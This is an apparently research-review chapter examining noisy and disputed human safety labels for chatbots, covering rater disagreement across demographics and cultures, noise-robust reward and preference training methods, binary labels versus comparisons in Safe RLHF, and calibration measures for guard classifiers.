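Speed is good evidence of carelessness. The median rater took about two minutes per conversation, and someone who regularly takes a quarter of that probably hasn't read the conversation and answered all 16 questions properly. Identical labels are weaker evidence, because a person who believes that a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone might read all 350 conversations and call every one safe. When rating how well a chatbot kept to proper boundaries, one psychiatrist in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* gave 332 of 360 answers the same score. The researchers interpreted this as a different clinical standard, but a filter for repeated labels might have removed this psychiatrist from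 the data.

The published counts also show that the DICES filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Men may have rushed more often, or more of them may have thought everything was safe. Restoring the 19 removed raters would lower the share of unsafe ratings from 33% to 28% if they had all always answered "safe", and raise it to 43% if they had all always answered "unsafe".

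A later analysis of the same data also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, though the researchers inspected their answers before removing anyone. Using this criterion in a study of disagreement is awkward because it makes the remaining raters look more alike. A better check would combine timing with a few items that all sincere raters would answer the same way, and with the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere beliefs from error. The released data include the flagged raters, so other researchers can test whether a result holds without the filter.

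### What combinations of traits explain

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. At those rates, the majority label from a panel of three would be "unsafe" 30% of the time if all three raters were White and 78% of the time if all three were Black.

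The example comes from Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, who pooled both parts of DICES to study 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. They used a multilevel model, which in outline is

tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + rater's own strictness + conversation's own risk + effects of the rater's traits

The terms for individual raters and conversations prevent the common mistake of counting one strict young rater who labelled 350 conversations as 350 separate pieces of evidence that young people are strict. The model is Bayesian, so it also gives a probability that each effect exists and a probability that it is large.

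The researchers then modeled combinations of traits. Suppose women in one ethnic group flag ten percentage points more replies than men in the same group, and women in another flag ten points fewer. If the groups are equally large, the average difference between women and men is zero, and a model that treats gender and ethnicity separately will miss both differences. Homan and colleagues found a similar pattern. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to do so. For gender alone, the estimated probability of a difference was 89%, but the probability of a large difference was only 38%.

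Some groups also responded more strongly to severity. Among Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. Among White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters. The most striking estimate was that Indigenous raters with at most a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but its interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference. The paper is also inconsistent about age, reporting in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

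Overall, the combinations add little. Traits and the phase of data collection together explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings, and including combinations raised this to 29.7%. Even the 28.1% overstates the role of traits, because the phases used different conversations and the researchers found that phase made the largest difference. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise reports only a weak demographic signal in DICES, but a strong one in a dataset of toxic comments.

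*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the 150 prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistent raters, reports a similar result. The researchers collected ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures from each of 100 American raters. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27.3%. The researchers point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation is between prompts. Still, knowing a rater's age, gender, education and politics does little to help a developer predict how she will rate a given prompt.

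These results are compatible with the lynching example because ethnicity can matter a great deal for a few replies that touch a group's history and hardly at all for the rest, which makes its average effect small. Developers will miss those few replies if they look only at averages. They will also overestimate how well a demographic quota represents people's views if they look only at striking examples.

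### Images and the question "harmful to whom?"

Panel studies of images show that safety ratings depend on what raters are asked. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited about 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated roughly 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with the prompts that produced them. Raters scored each image twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the results more fully.

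The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences between groups are small, and they shrink further when people judge harm to others rather than to themselves. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose harm raters have in mind. If the instructions ask only whether an image is harmful, each rater has to decide whose harm to consider.

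Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black raters of Generation Z. This is better evidence than the DICES models give that combinations of demographic traits matter, but members of that group still often disagreed with each other. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the group's agreement with outsiders was about the same, its internal agreement was about 0.33. The researchers had chosen images on which safety experts were divided, so raters would probably disagree less about ordinary images.

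In the image study, experts were often more lenient than the diverse panel, the opposite of the pattern in DICES. About 25% of images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the panel. The gap was widest for stereotypes and other forms of bias. One rater objected, for example, that a picture of a secretary did not need to show a provocatively posed woman. Even careful experts will miss a harm if the written policy they apply leaves it out. Some of the reversal may also come from the scoring, because the researchers used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

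### Severity scales

A harm score is useful for setting different cost ratios only if higher scores mean worse harm. Suppose one rater scores safe images 1 and unsafe images 3, while another scores them 0 and 1 respectively. Both separate the images perfectly, but a developer who treats scores of 2 and above as unsafe will conclude that the second rater judged every image safe.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that do not assume raters use the scale in the same way. The first measures whether items are more likely to be unsafe as a rater's score rises. The second measures whether the rater gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones. A rater who uses only the two ends of the scale could do well on the second measure without distinguishing degrees of harm.

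Both measurements require a standard for what counts as unsafe. Mishra and colleagues use either the labels of trained raters who follow a policy or the scores of the other crowd raters. The choice can change which raters look competent. Someone who gives high scores to stereotypes that the policy ignores will seem unresponsive to severity when compared with the trained raters, but may seem perceptive when compared with the other crowd raters.

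In the 2024 image study, White raters used the scores 3 and 4 least often and Black raters used them most. When White raters did use those scores, they agreed with the experts more than other groups did. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that White raters may be better at judging severity, but the same figures would arise if the experts' policy matched White raters' concerns more closely.

### Differences between countries

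An American panel can't show what people elsewhere would object to. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that report both their raters' demographics and geographical background. They found eight, including DICES-990 and the image panel. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a map based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, authority and tolerance.

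In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict her ratings even after the model accounted for demographics. The effect was modest, as it was for the traits in the American panels. On average, zones accounted for about 5% of the remaining differences between raters. Combinations of zone and demographics improved the predictions only in the largest dataset.

The researchers also estimated how many items a narrow panel would misclassify. They divided the map into four quadrants and counted the items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets. In DICES-990, 107 conversations were unsafe only to the quadrant that includes India and 23 only to the one that includes the United States, so a panel from just one of these countries would miss the other's concerns.

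The 10% figure depends on a lenient standard. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the estimated probability that only one quadrant objects is above one half, and a quadrant can be included with as few as three ratings. Two "unsafe" ratings out of three in one quadrant and none out of three in another are enough. If 30% of people in both quadrants object to an item, it will qualify by chance about one time in six with three ratings from each. DICES-990 has many more ratings per item, so chance matters less there. When the researchers raised the required probability to 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%.

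### Learning each rater's rules

Demographic studies show who disagrees, but not whether the cause is a slip, an unclear rule or a difference of values. Asking raters to explain each label is expensive, and people often give reasons that did not drive their decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from her labels. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. It works in four steps:

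1. A language model reads the dataset and lists concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition". Software removes near-duplicates. For BeaverTails this left 483 concepts. The list for DICES also describes behaviour, for example "model: asks a follow-up question".
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each item, without judging whether they are harmful.
3. For each rater, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, predict an "unsafe" label. It assumes an item is safe until some concept counts against it.
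4. The researchers compare two models and list the rules that appear in only one of them.

The researchers first tested the method on language models acting as raters. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules correctly reflected the difference. Across five language models and two datasets, the simple models reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. The researchers also had GPT-4o edit unsafe items to remove the concepts that made them unsafe according to a policy model. In most cases the rater's new label matched the policy model's prediction, which suggests that the rules capture causes as well as correlations.

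For DICES, researchers trained a model on each rater's labels and compared it with one trained on the gold labels. Three patterns stood out. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to continue a harmful topic.

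Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a task error, because raters were supposed to judge only the reply. They attribute the other two to an unclear policy, since raters had no guidance on whether changing the subject was acceptable. To find differences in values, they compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replies with warm remarks about the wonders of nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters were more likely than others to object when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

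People still have to decide which kind of disagreement each rule found by the model represents. This can be hard even for the apparent task error. The DICES screen highlighted the last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. If the raters saw similar wording, the instruction partly caused the error. The flat-Earth case could reflect different values, or different beliefs about whether a gentle change of subject works.

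The method also explains only why some raters are stricter than the experts, because it looks for rules that a rater has and the gold-label model lacks. In DICES, conflicts in which the majority label was more lenient than the experts' label were far more common. The researchers also used all 43,050 ratings, including those from the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged as unreliable.

Language models also disagree when they serve as raters. Any two of the five models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails items about drugs and weapons. Oesterling and colleagues infer that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the dataset could change if other people relabelled it. Inferring this about people from five fairly small or old models is a big leap, though BeaverTails' own raters disagreed at a similar rate, about 18%.

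Some of these conflicts look like differences in policy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several language models gave fairly similar safety judgments on violence. But Anthropic's Haiku rated most answers in a misuse category unsafe, on the grounds that chatbots should not give such advice in regulated fields. Replacing human raters with one language model would remove the visible disagreement, but the labels would then reflect that model's policy.

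### Whose judgment should count

The right way to combine ratings depends partly on who the reply could harm. If it could hurt the person reading it, each rater is an authority on her own reaction, and the share of raters who object is an estimate of the chance that the next reader will. Raters judging whether a reply could help someone build a bomb are guessing about a fact, so one chemist may be right even when 99 other people are wrong.

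Majority vote is still the most common way to resolve disagreement between raters. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and 9 that discard disputed items. A majority vote gives every rater an equal say and stops one unusual rater from deciding the label. But it represents the panel, which may not resemble the people a reply affects. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that the majority's rules were closest to those of Generation Z, women, White raters and college graduates, who were the largest groups in their categories. The survey also found no information about who the annotators were for 78 datasets, more than half, so outsiders can't check whom a majority represents.

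Having experts decide the label makes the most sense when judging a harm requires specialist knowledge, as with dangerous medical advice. Experts can also apply a company's policy more consistently than a crowd. But experts still differ in their standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the psychiatrists differed systematically, with the strictest and most lenient 1.25 standard deviations apart. The image study also raises the danger that experts share a blind spot.

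A clearer written policy would prevent many disputes between raters. If the DICES instructions had specified whether changing the subject counts as a safe reply, raters would have disagreed less. *Web(er) of Hate* draws on a distinction between projects meant to have everyone apply one rule, where a single label is appropriate, and projects meant to record people's different views, where a single label defeats the purpose. Clarifying a policy can also mean taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues mention a principle that asks a chatbot to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Once a developer picks one meaning of those words, raters will agree more, but the public will disagree as much as before.

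Another approach is to model each rater separately. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a developer chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how each member would vote on a new item. For a reply about lynching, the developer could give Black jurors more seats. The developer thus chooses explicitly whose views count, whereas with majority vote this depends on who was recruited.

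Some evidence supports modelling individuals. In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings and predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 points when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. But 100 ratings per person is a lot to collect, and an error of 20 points is still large. Choosing jurors by demographic group is easier but much less informative, because demographic traits explain so little of the disagreement. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models did not reliably predict the judgments of cultural quadrants. A simulated jury may therefore appear to represent a group without reflecting its members' views. Even if the predictions were accurate, the developer would still pick the jury and could pick one that approves the product.

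A developer can avoid choosing a jury by training on the spread of votes. If a share q of the raters call an item unsafe, the model's loss for predicting a probability p is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p equals q. For the lynching reply, q is 61/104, or 0.59, so training moves p towards 0.59, which reflects the raters' disagreement. A majority label would mark the reply as unsafe and move p towards 1. Training on each vote separately has the same effect as training on q, so the method needs no new kind of data. With three raters, however, q can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

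A learned value of 0.2 could mean that one-fifth of raters clicked carelessly, share a moral conviction or noticed a real danger. If the harm is offence to the reader, a developer can correct the value for careless clicks, then treat it much like an ordinary probability of harm and apply the decision threshold. But the value will be far too low for bomb instructions that only a few raters recognise. The 0.59 average also hides who objects, because it combines 0.36 among White raters with 0.70 among Black raters, and it would change if the panel had a different mix.

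The most protective proposal is to flag whatever any group finds unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules found only in underrepresented groups to the model of the majority's rules. This protects people whom a majority would outvote, and it suits harms that fall on one group. However, it also lets any group block content for everyone else. In DICES-990, it would block the 130 conversations (13%) that only one country's raters, as a group, considered unsafe, all of which are false alarms by the other country's standard.

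The proposal can also turn raters' mistakes into rules the system follows. If a group's distinctive rule comes from raters who judged the user's message instead of the reply, adding it would make the system block good replies to hostile users. Someone would first have to read each rule and decide whether it expresses a concern or a misunderstanding. Saakyan and colleagues suggest a more limited use of models, picking out items that probably divide cultures and sending those to a broader human panel. Their best model scored 0.72 on this task, only slightly better than the 0.67 it would get by calling every item divisive, so some items that need the broader panel would still not reach it.

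## Experiments that add or remove errors in safety labels

Audits rely on agreement between raters because real safety labels have no known correct answers to check them against. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing errors themselves. They treat a dataset's labels as correct, flip some of them by a rule, train a model on the result and test it on labels they left unchanged. Because they know which labels they flipped, they can measure how much damage the errors do and how much of it a correction undoes.

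The drawback of adding errors is that researchers have to invent the rule for doing so. A correction method may do well because it suits that rule, then do worse on real raters' mistakes. The labels the researchers treat as correct also contain the original raters' errors. If those raters overlooked the same kind of hazard in the training and test data, a model that also overlooks it is scored as correct.

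### Flip rates for each answer

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates separate flip rates for each answer. They tested it on three datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, whose severity levels they converted to binary labels. They don't give the cut-off, so minor harm could have either label. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. They trained a model on the clean labels and used its predicted probabilities to set each answer's chance of a flip, scaled to a chosen average for each class.

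Pan and colleagues call the preferred answer positive. In PKU-SafeRLHF this must be the safe one, because a chatbot trained to raise the model's score became safer. Their μ is therefore a false-alarm rate and their ν a miss rate. If unsafe is the positive class instead, the two letters swap and the method's central formula reads

recovered label = (y − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

where y is 1 for an answer marked unsafe and 0 for one marked safe. If raters miss 30% of hazards and raise false alarms on 5% of safe answers, an "unsafe" mark becomes 1.46 and a "safe" mark becomes −0.08. Neither is a possible label, but the average over the raters' random mistakes is 1 for a truly unsafe answer and 0 for a truly safe one.

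A small network predicts the flip rates from a language model's internal representation of each answer. Training adjusts the rates until the recovered labels resemble the clean ones. To measure the resemblance, an algorithm matches answers with noisy labels to answers with clean labels so that the total penalty is as low as possible. A match has a higher penalty if the recovered label differs from the clean label or if the two answers are dissimilar.

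The penalty for dissimilar answers is essential because without it, the network could get the overall share of unsafe answers right but label the wrong answers unsafe. Once the rates settle, they go into the corrected loss used to train the final scoring model.

Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under certain conditions. One condition is that the answers similar to any given answer include both safe and unsafe ones. This is plausible for borderline answers but not for blatant hazards, because any answer very similar to a working bomb recipe is also unsafe.

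The table shows how well models trained on the flipped PKU-SafeRLHF labels predicted the clean test labels. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average label for every answer.

| Training method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for everything | 0.689 |
| CleanRM's flip rates with a different correction | 0.735 |
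| Best of 20 rival methods | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 |

The single flip rate did not account for differences between classes or between answers, and both limitations contribute to the gap between 0.689 and 0.803. Most of the gap probably comes from the differences between answers, because a rival method that uses clean labels to estimate a separate rate for each class reached only 0.702.

Correcting the labels also helped more than using a larger model. Without correction, the variance explained was 0.635 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.673 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With CleanRM's correction, it was 0.776 for the smaller model.

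The damage was worst on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, where the uncorrected model scored −0.187 and CleanRM scored 0.343. The published errors imply that about a tenth of HelpSteer's test labels belong to the rarer class, compared with nearly half in PKU-SafeRLHF. Label errors may therefore do more harm when one class is rare, and hazards are rare in ordinary use.

CleanRM's lead depends partly on the measure. Variance explained gives heavy weight to large errors, and five of the 20 competing methods had a smaller average absolute error on PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither measure separates missed hazards from false alarms, so a developer who considers one of these errors much worse than the other can't tell from these results which method is best.

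Pan and colleagues then used the scoring models to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of requests designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of the language model Qwen3-8B's answers that another language model judged safe was 0.665 with the uncorrected scoring model, 0.749 with the best rival tested and 0.794 with CleanRM. The judge was told to count any refusal of a harmful request as safe. The researchers did not test harmless requests, so some of the gain could have come with more refusals of those.

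The researchers also report no score for a model trained on the original labels without any flips, so it is unclear how much of the performance lost to the flips CleanRM recovered. In further tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, the variance explained stayed above 0.80 at every flip rate from 5% to 20%, even with a fifth as many clean labels. The method may be robust, or the artificial errors may have been easy to learn. A language model generated the flips, and CleanRM predicts them from a language model's representation of the answer. Mistakes that people make because they lack specialist knowledge may not be predictable from that representation.

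### Flipped comparisons

*When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons. Xu and colleagues train a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), but their loss includes a separate chance for each pair that its preference label was flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, needs no clean labels. A simple statistical model predicts the chance of a flip from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are to the chatbot and how differently it scores them. Xu and colleagues reason that long or confusing answers are harder to judge. This is plausible for safety labels too, since a long answer can hide a dangerous detail.

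A warm-up trains the flip model first, using what the chatbot has learned early in training. This relies on networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual errors. After the warm-up, training alternates between the chatbot and the flip model. In a test with 20% of pairs flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

To create the errors, the researchers built another flip model from the same kinds of features and swapped every pair it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. The table shows how often a small chatbot, Pythia-1B, then scored the two answers of a clean test pair in the right order. UltraFeedback contains ratings of general quality, and HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with larger differences between the answers.

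| Pairs flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback rises as the share of flipped pairs grows from 10% to 40%, probably because more flips made the rule behind them easier to learn. The flips followed a fixed threshold, and the loss reverses a label's effect when the estimated chance of a flip is above one half, so a model that has learned the rule can correct the flipped pairs. Human errors are unlikely to be so regular. If careful raters spot hazards in long answers that most raters miss, this method could reverse some of the careful raters' correct labels.

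FA-DPO's gains over DPO are smaller without added flips. Xu and colleagues also measured the win rate, which is how often a language model rated the trained chatbot's answers above the starting model's. With no added flips, the win rate on UltraFeedback was 67.0% for DPO and 66.9% for FA-DPO, and on HH_Golden it was 87.0% for DPO and 88.7% for FA-DPO. With 40% of pairs flipped, the win rate on HH_Golden was 26.9% for DPO and 78.6% for FA-DPO.

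On UltraFeedback, however, DPO still had a 64.4% win rate with 40% of pairs flipped, even though it ranked test pairs little better than chance. Accuracy on comparisons can therefore be a poor measure of how much label errors harm the finished chatbot.

### Training that tolerates flipped safety preferences

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShaPO, a method that tries to keep a few wrong labels from having a large effect on the model, without estimating flip rates. ShaPO first finds the 1% of internal components most closely linked to the difference between safe and unsafe answers. At every fifth training step, it shifts those components slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then updates the model to do well despite the shift. This is meant to make the model's safety behaviour less sensitive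 to small changes to its parameters.

To test ShaPO, researchers flipped up to 40% of the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated on clean data. One version of ShaPO, which learns from the preferences themselves, outperformed DPO and several noise-tolerant variants at every flip rate. Another version, which takes its training targets from a cost model, performed best.

The result for the cost-model version is weak evidence of tolerance to noise. That version uses a cost model that the Safe RLHF team had already trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels before anyone flipped them. Flipping the preferences also cannot affect the published loss. When the two answers in a pair swap places, the cost model's target changes with them and the loss stays the same. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the advantage to a training signal independent of the corrupted labels.

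ShaPO also helped when no labels were deliberately flipped. After training on the original PKU-SafeRLHF preferences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 26.6% of test prompts with DPO, 4.4% with the best rival method and 2.8% with the preference-based version of ShaPO. The adjustment to the components did little on its own. Adding it to plain DPO reduced the unsafe share on four other benchmarks only from 28.8% to 26.3%, and slightly increased it on PKU-SafeRLHF.

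One rival method, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's corrected loss for comparisons, cut the unsafe share on PKU-SafeRLHF to 6.6% when no label flips were added. It may have corrected for real errors in the dataset. But it also keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart after the model agrees with the label, so it may just have trained the model harder towards safety. Yang and colleagues measured only safety in these tests, so they would not have detected an increase in over-refusal.

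The three methods rely on different assumptions:

| Method | Main assumption | Extra information | Gain without added flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRM | An answer's content predicts its flip rates | Clean labels for 5% of the data | Not tested |
| FA-DPO | Length, predictability and score gap predict flips | None | Higher accuracy, but little or no change in win rate |
| ShaPO, preferences only | Stable parameters limit the effect of errors | Safety labels to locate the components | Fewer unsafe answers |
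| ShaPO with a cost model | The cost model is reliable | A cost model trained on the same dataset | Fewest unsafe answers |

CleanRM seems the best fit for a developer who can pay experts to check a sample of labels, as long as the sample includes the hazards raters tend to miss. FA-DPO is cheaper but depends more on an assumption about what makes raters err.

### Errors in one direction

These three sets of experiments don't measure whether missed hazards in the labels do more damage than false alarms, which safety developers also need to know. CleanRM's artificial noise flips labels in both directions within the same dataset, while the tests of FA-DPO and ShaPO reverse the ranking within pairs of responses. A direct test would flip only unsafe labels to safe in one copy of a dataset and only safe labels to unsafe in another, then compare the models trained on each.

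In theory, missed hazards in the labels make a model miss more hazards, and false alarms in the labels make it raise more false alarms. At a cut-off of one half, these effects cancel when the two error rates are equal. Pan and colleagues used equal average rates when they varied the amount of noise, so those tests may understate the harm from labels in which one type of error is more common.

The comparison also depends on whether researchers flip the same number of labels in each class or the same share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. Flipping 25 unsafe labels in one copy of the dataset marks half of the unsafe answers as safe, while flipping 25 safe labels in another copy marks only 2.6% of the safe answers as unsafe. Flipping half of each class would instead change 25 labels in the first copy and 475 in the second.

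### Binary labels or comparisons

Developers can also reduce errors by asking raters a different question. Dai and colleagues tested whether the comparisons in Safe RLHF add anything to the binary labels. They replaced the combined cost model with the raw score of a safety classifier and retrained the chatbot. GPT-4 then compared the retrained chatbot's answers with those of the original chatbot. Training with the classifier's score improved harmlessness much less than training with the combined cost model. Dai and colleagues conclude that comparisons indicate the direction in which training should change the chatbot, and that binary labels indicate whether it is already safe enough.

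Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons make the cost model worse. Even if two answers are both harmless, a rater must rank one as less safe, and the loss then pushes their costs apart. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of labels, since K answers have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 pairs. With enough pairs, they argue, an answer that raters marked safe can end up with a positive cost, which classifies it as unsafe.

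Their example has two safe answers. The safer one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has a cost of C. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on C is

−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

When N is about twice K, the loss is lowest at C = 0.1, just on the unsafe side of zero. Five answers form ten pairs, so the researchers conclude that five answers are enough to cause the error.

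The example differs from the published Safe RLHF loss, which includes the binary labels of both answers in every comparison. In the published loss, the label term therefore grows as fast as the comparison term, so N replaces K in the formula and the best value of C is −0.45 for any number of comparisons. The example also treats all ten pairs as repeats of one comparison, although each of the five answers appears in only four pairs.

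In a second example, Pandit and colleagues calculate a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model already orders correctly. But they reverse the ranking by Dai and colleagues, treating the more harmful answer as the safer one. With the original ranking, the loss is about 0.44.

A milder version of the objection still holds. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so differences in cost between harmless answers affect training even when both costs are below zero. A chatbot may learn to avoid useful answers because raters judged others slightly safer.

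Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model using only binary labels on 2,500 questions and answers, including harmless answers with alarming words. One such answer says that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model classified it as unsafe, while theirs classified it as safe.

Pandit and colleagues also trained their own model on Safe RLHF's data and tested it and the Safe RLHF model on the same 1,000 examples. Their model classified 97% correctly. The Safe RLHF model caught all 534 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of 85% to 96% for their models. All of the Safe RLHF model's errors in this test were false alarms, which a misplaced threshold or a mismatch in how the text was prepared could produce. Pandit and colleagues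 don't report how well the model ranked these answers, so it is unclear whether moving the threshold would have fixed the problem.

Their most informative experiment changes the cost model and the training objective separately. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on cost during training, while Pandit and colleagues apply a fixed penalty only when the average cost exceeds its limit. Human evaluators judged the answers of the resulting chatbots:

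| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Binary labels only | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Binary labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 11 percentage points under Safe RLHF's objective and by 23 under the fixed penalty. But the two cost models differ in more than the type of label. The new model starts from Llama 2 Chat, a later model already tuned for conversation. It was trained on examples the researchers chose to correct known weaknesses, and the test prompts came from the same collection as those examples. The new model's scores also run from 0 to 1, whereas Safe RLHF's costs have no lower limit, so under the new model a very safe answer can offset less harm elsewhere in the average.

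Dai and colleagues' test is unbalanced in a different way, because their combined cost model learned from labels and comparisons, while the classifier learned only from labels. The result may therefore show the value of more human judgments rather than of comparisons in particular. They also measured success by comparing answers in pairs, so a chatbot could score higher by making an already safe answer safer. The four-way experiment counted safe answers, so the same improvement would not raise the chatbot's score.

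A fairer test would start both cost models from the same language model, use the same answers and spend the same amount of rater time on each type of label. It would match rater time because a comparison takes longer than a single label if the rater has to read two answers. Researchers would set each model's threshold on a separate clean sample, then count missed hazards and false alarms as well as comparing answers in pairs.

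## Calibration measurements on safety classifiers

The threshold formula works only with calibrated probabilities. Most measurements of calibration in real systems concern guard models, classifiers that screen users' prompts to a chatbot and its answers. Developers train guard models on the same kinds of labels as cost models.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the scored items into bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of its items that are unsafe, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

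ECE = sum over bins of (share of all items in the bin) × |average score − share unsafe|

Suppose a model scores 1,000 items and researchers use two bins. The lower bin has 900 items with an average score of 0.01, and 27 of them (3%) are unsafe. The upper bin has 100 items with an average score of 0.90, and 80 of them are unsafe. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.10, so

ECE = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028

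This ECE looks good, since researchers typically call calibration poor when ECE exceeds 0.10. But the lower bin, where a cautious threshold sits, contains three times as many hazards as the scores imply. At a cost ratio of 49, the threshold is 0.02, so if all 900 items in that bin score close to 0.01, the system passes them. The 27 hazards it misses count as much as 1,323 false alarms, while blocking all 900 items would have caused only 873. The gap of two percentage points hardly affects the ECE, but it leads to the wrong decision on most of the data.

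Guard studies often bin items by confidence instead, meaning the probability of the label the model predicts. An item with a 0.10 probability of being unsafe then shares a bin with an item at 0.90, because the model is 90% confident about both. If there are equal numbers of each, and 15% of the first kind and 95% of the second are unsafe, the model is right about 85% of the first and 95% of the second. Its average accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But 15% of the items it labels safe are unsafe, compared with the 10% implied by their scores.

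A low ECE can also accompany a high miss rate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items alone and 0.063 on harmless ones. This split exaggerates the problem and is weaker evidence than the miss rate, because even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap when researchers look at only one class. For example, nine in ten of the items it gives a 0.90 probability of harm are harmful, but when researchers count only harmful items, it is right about all of them.

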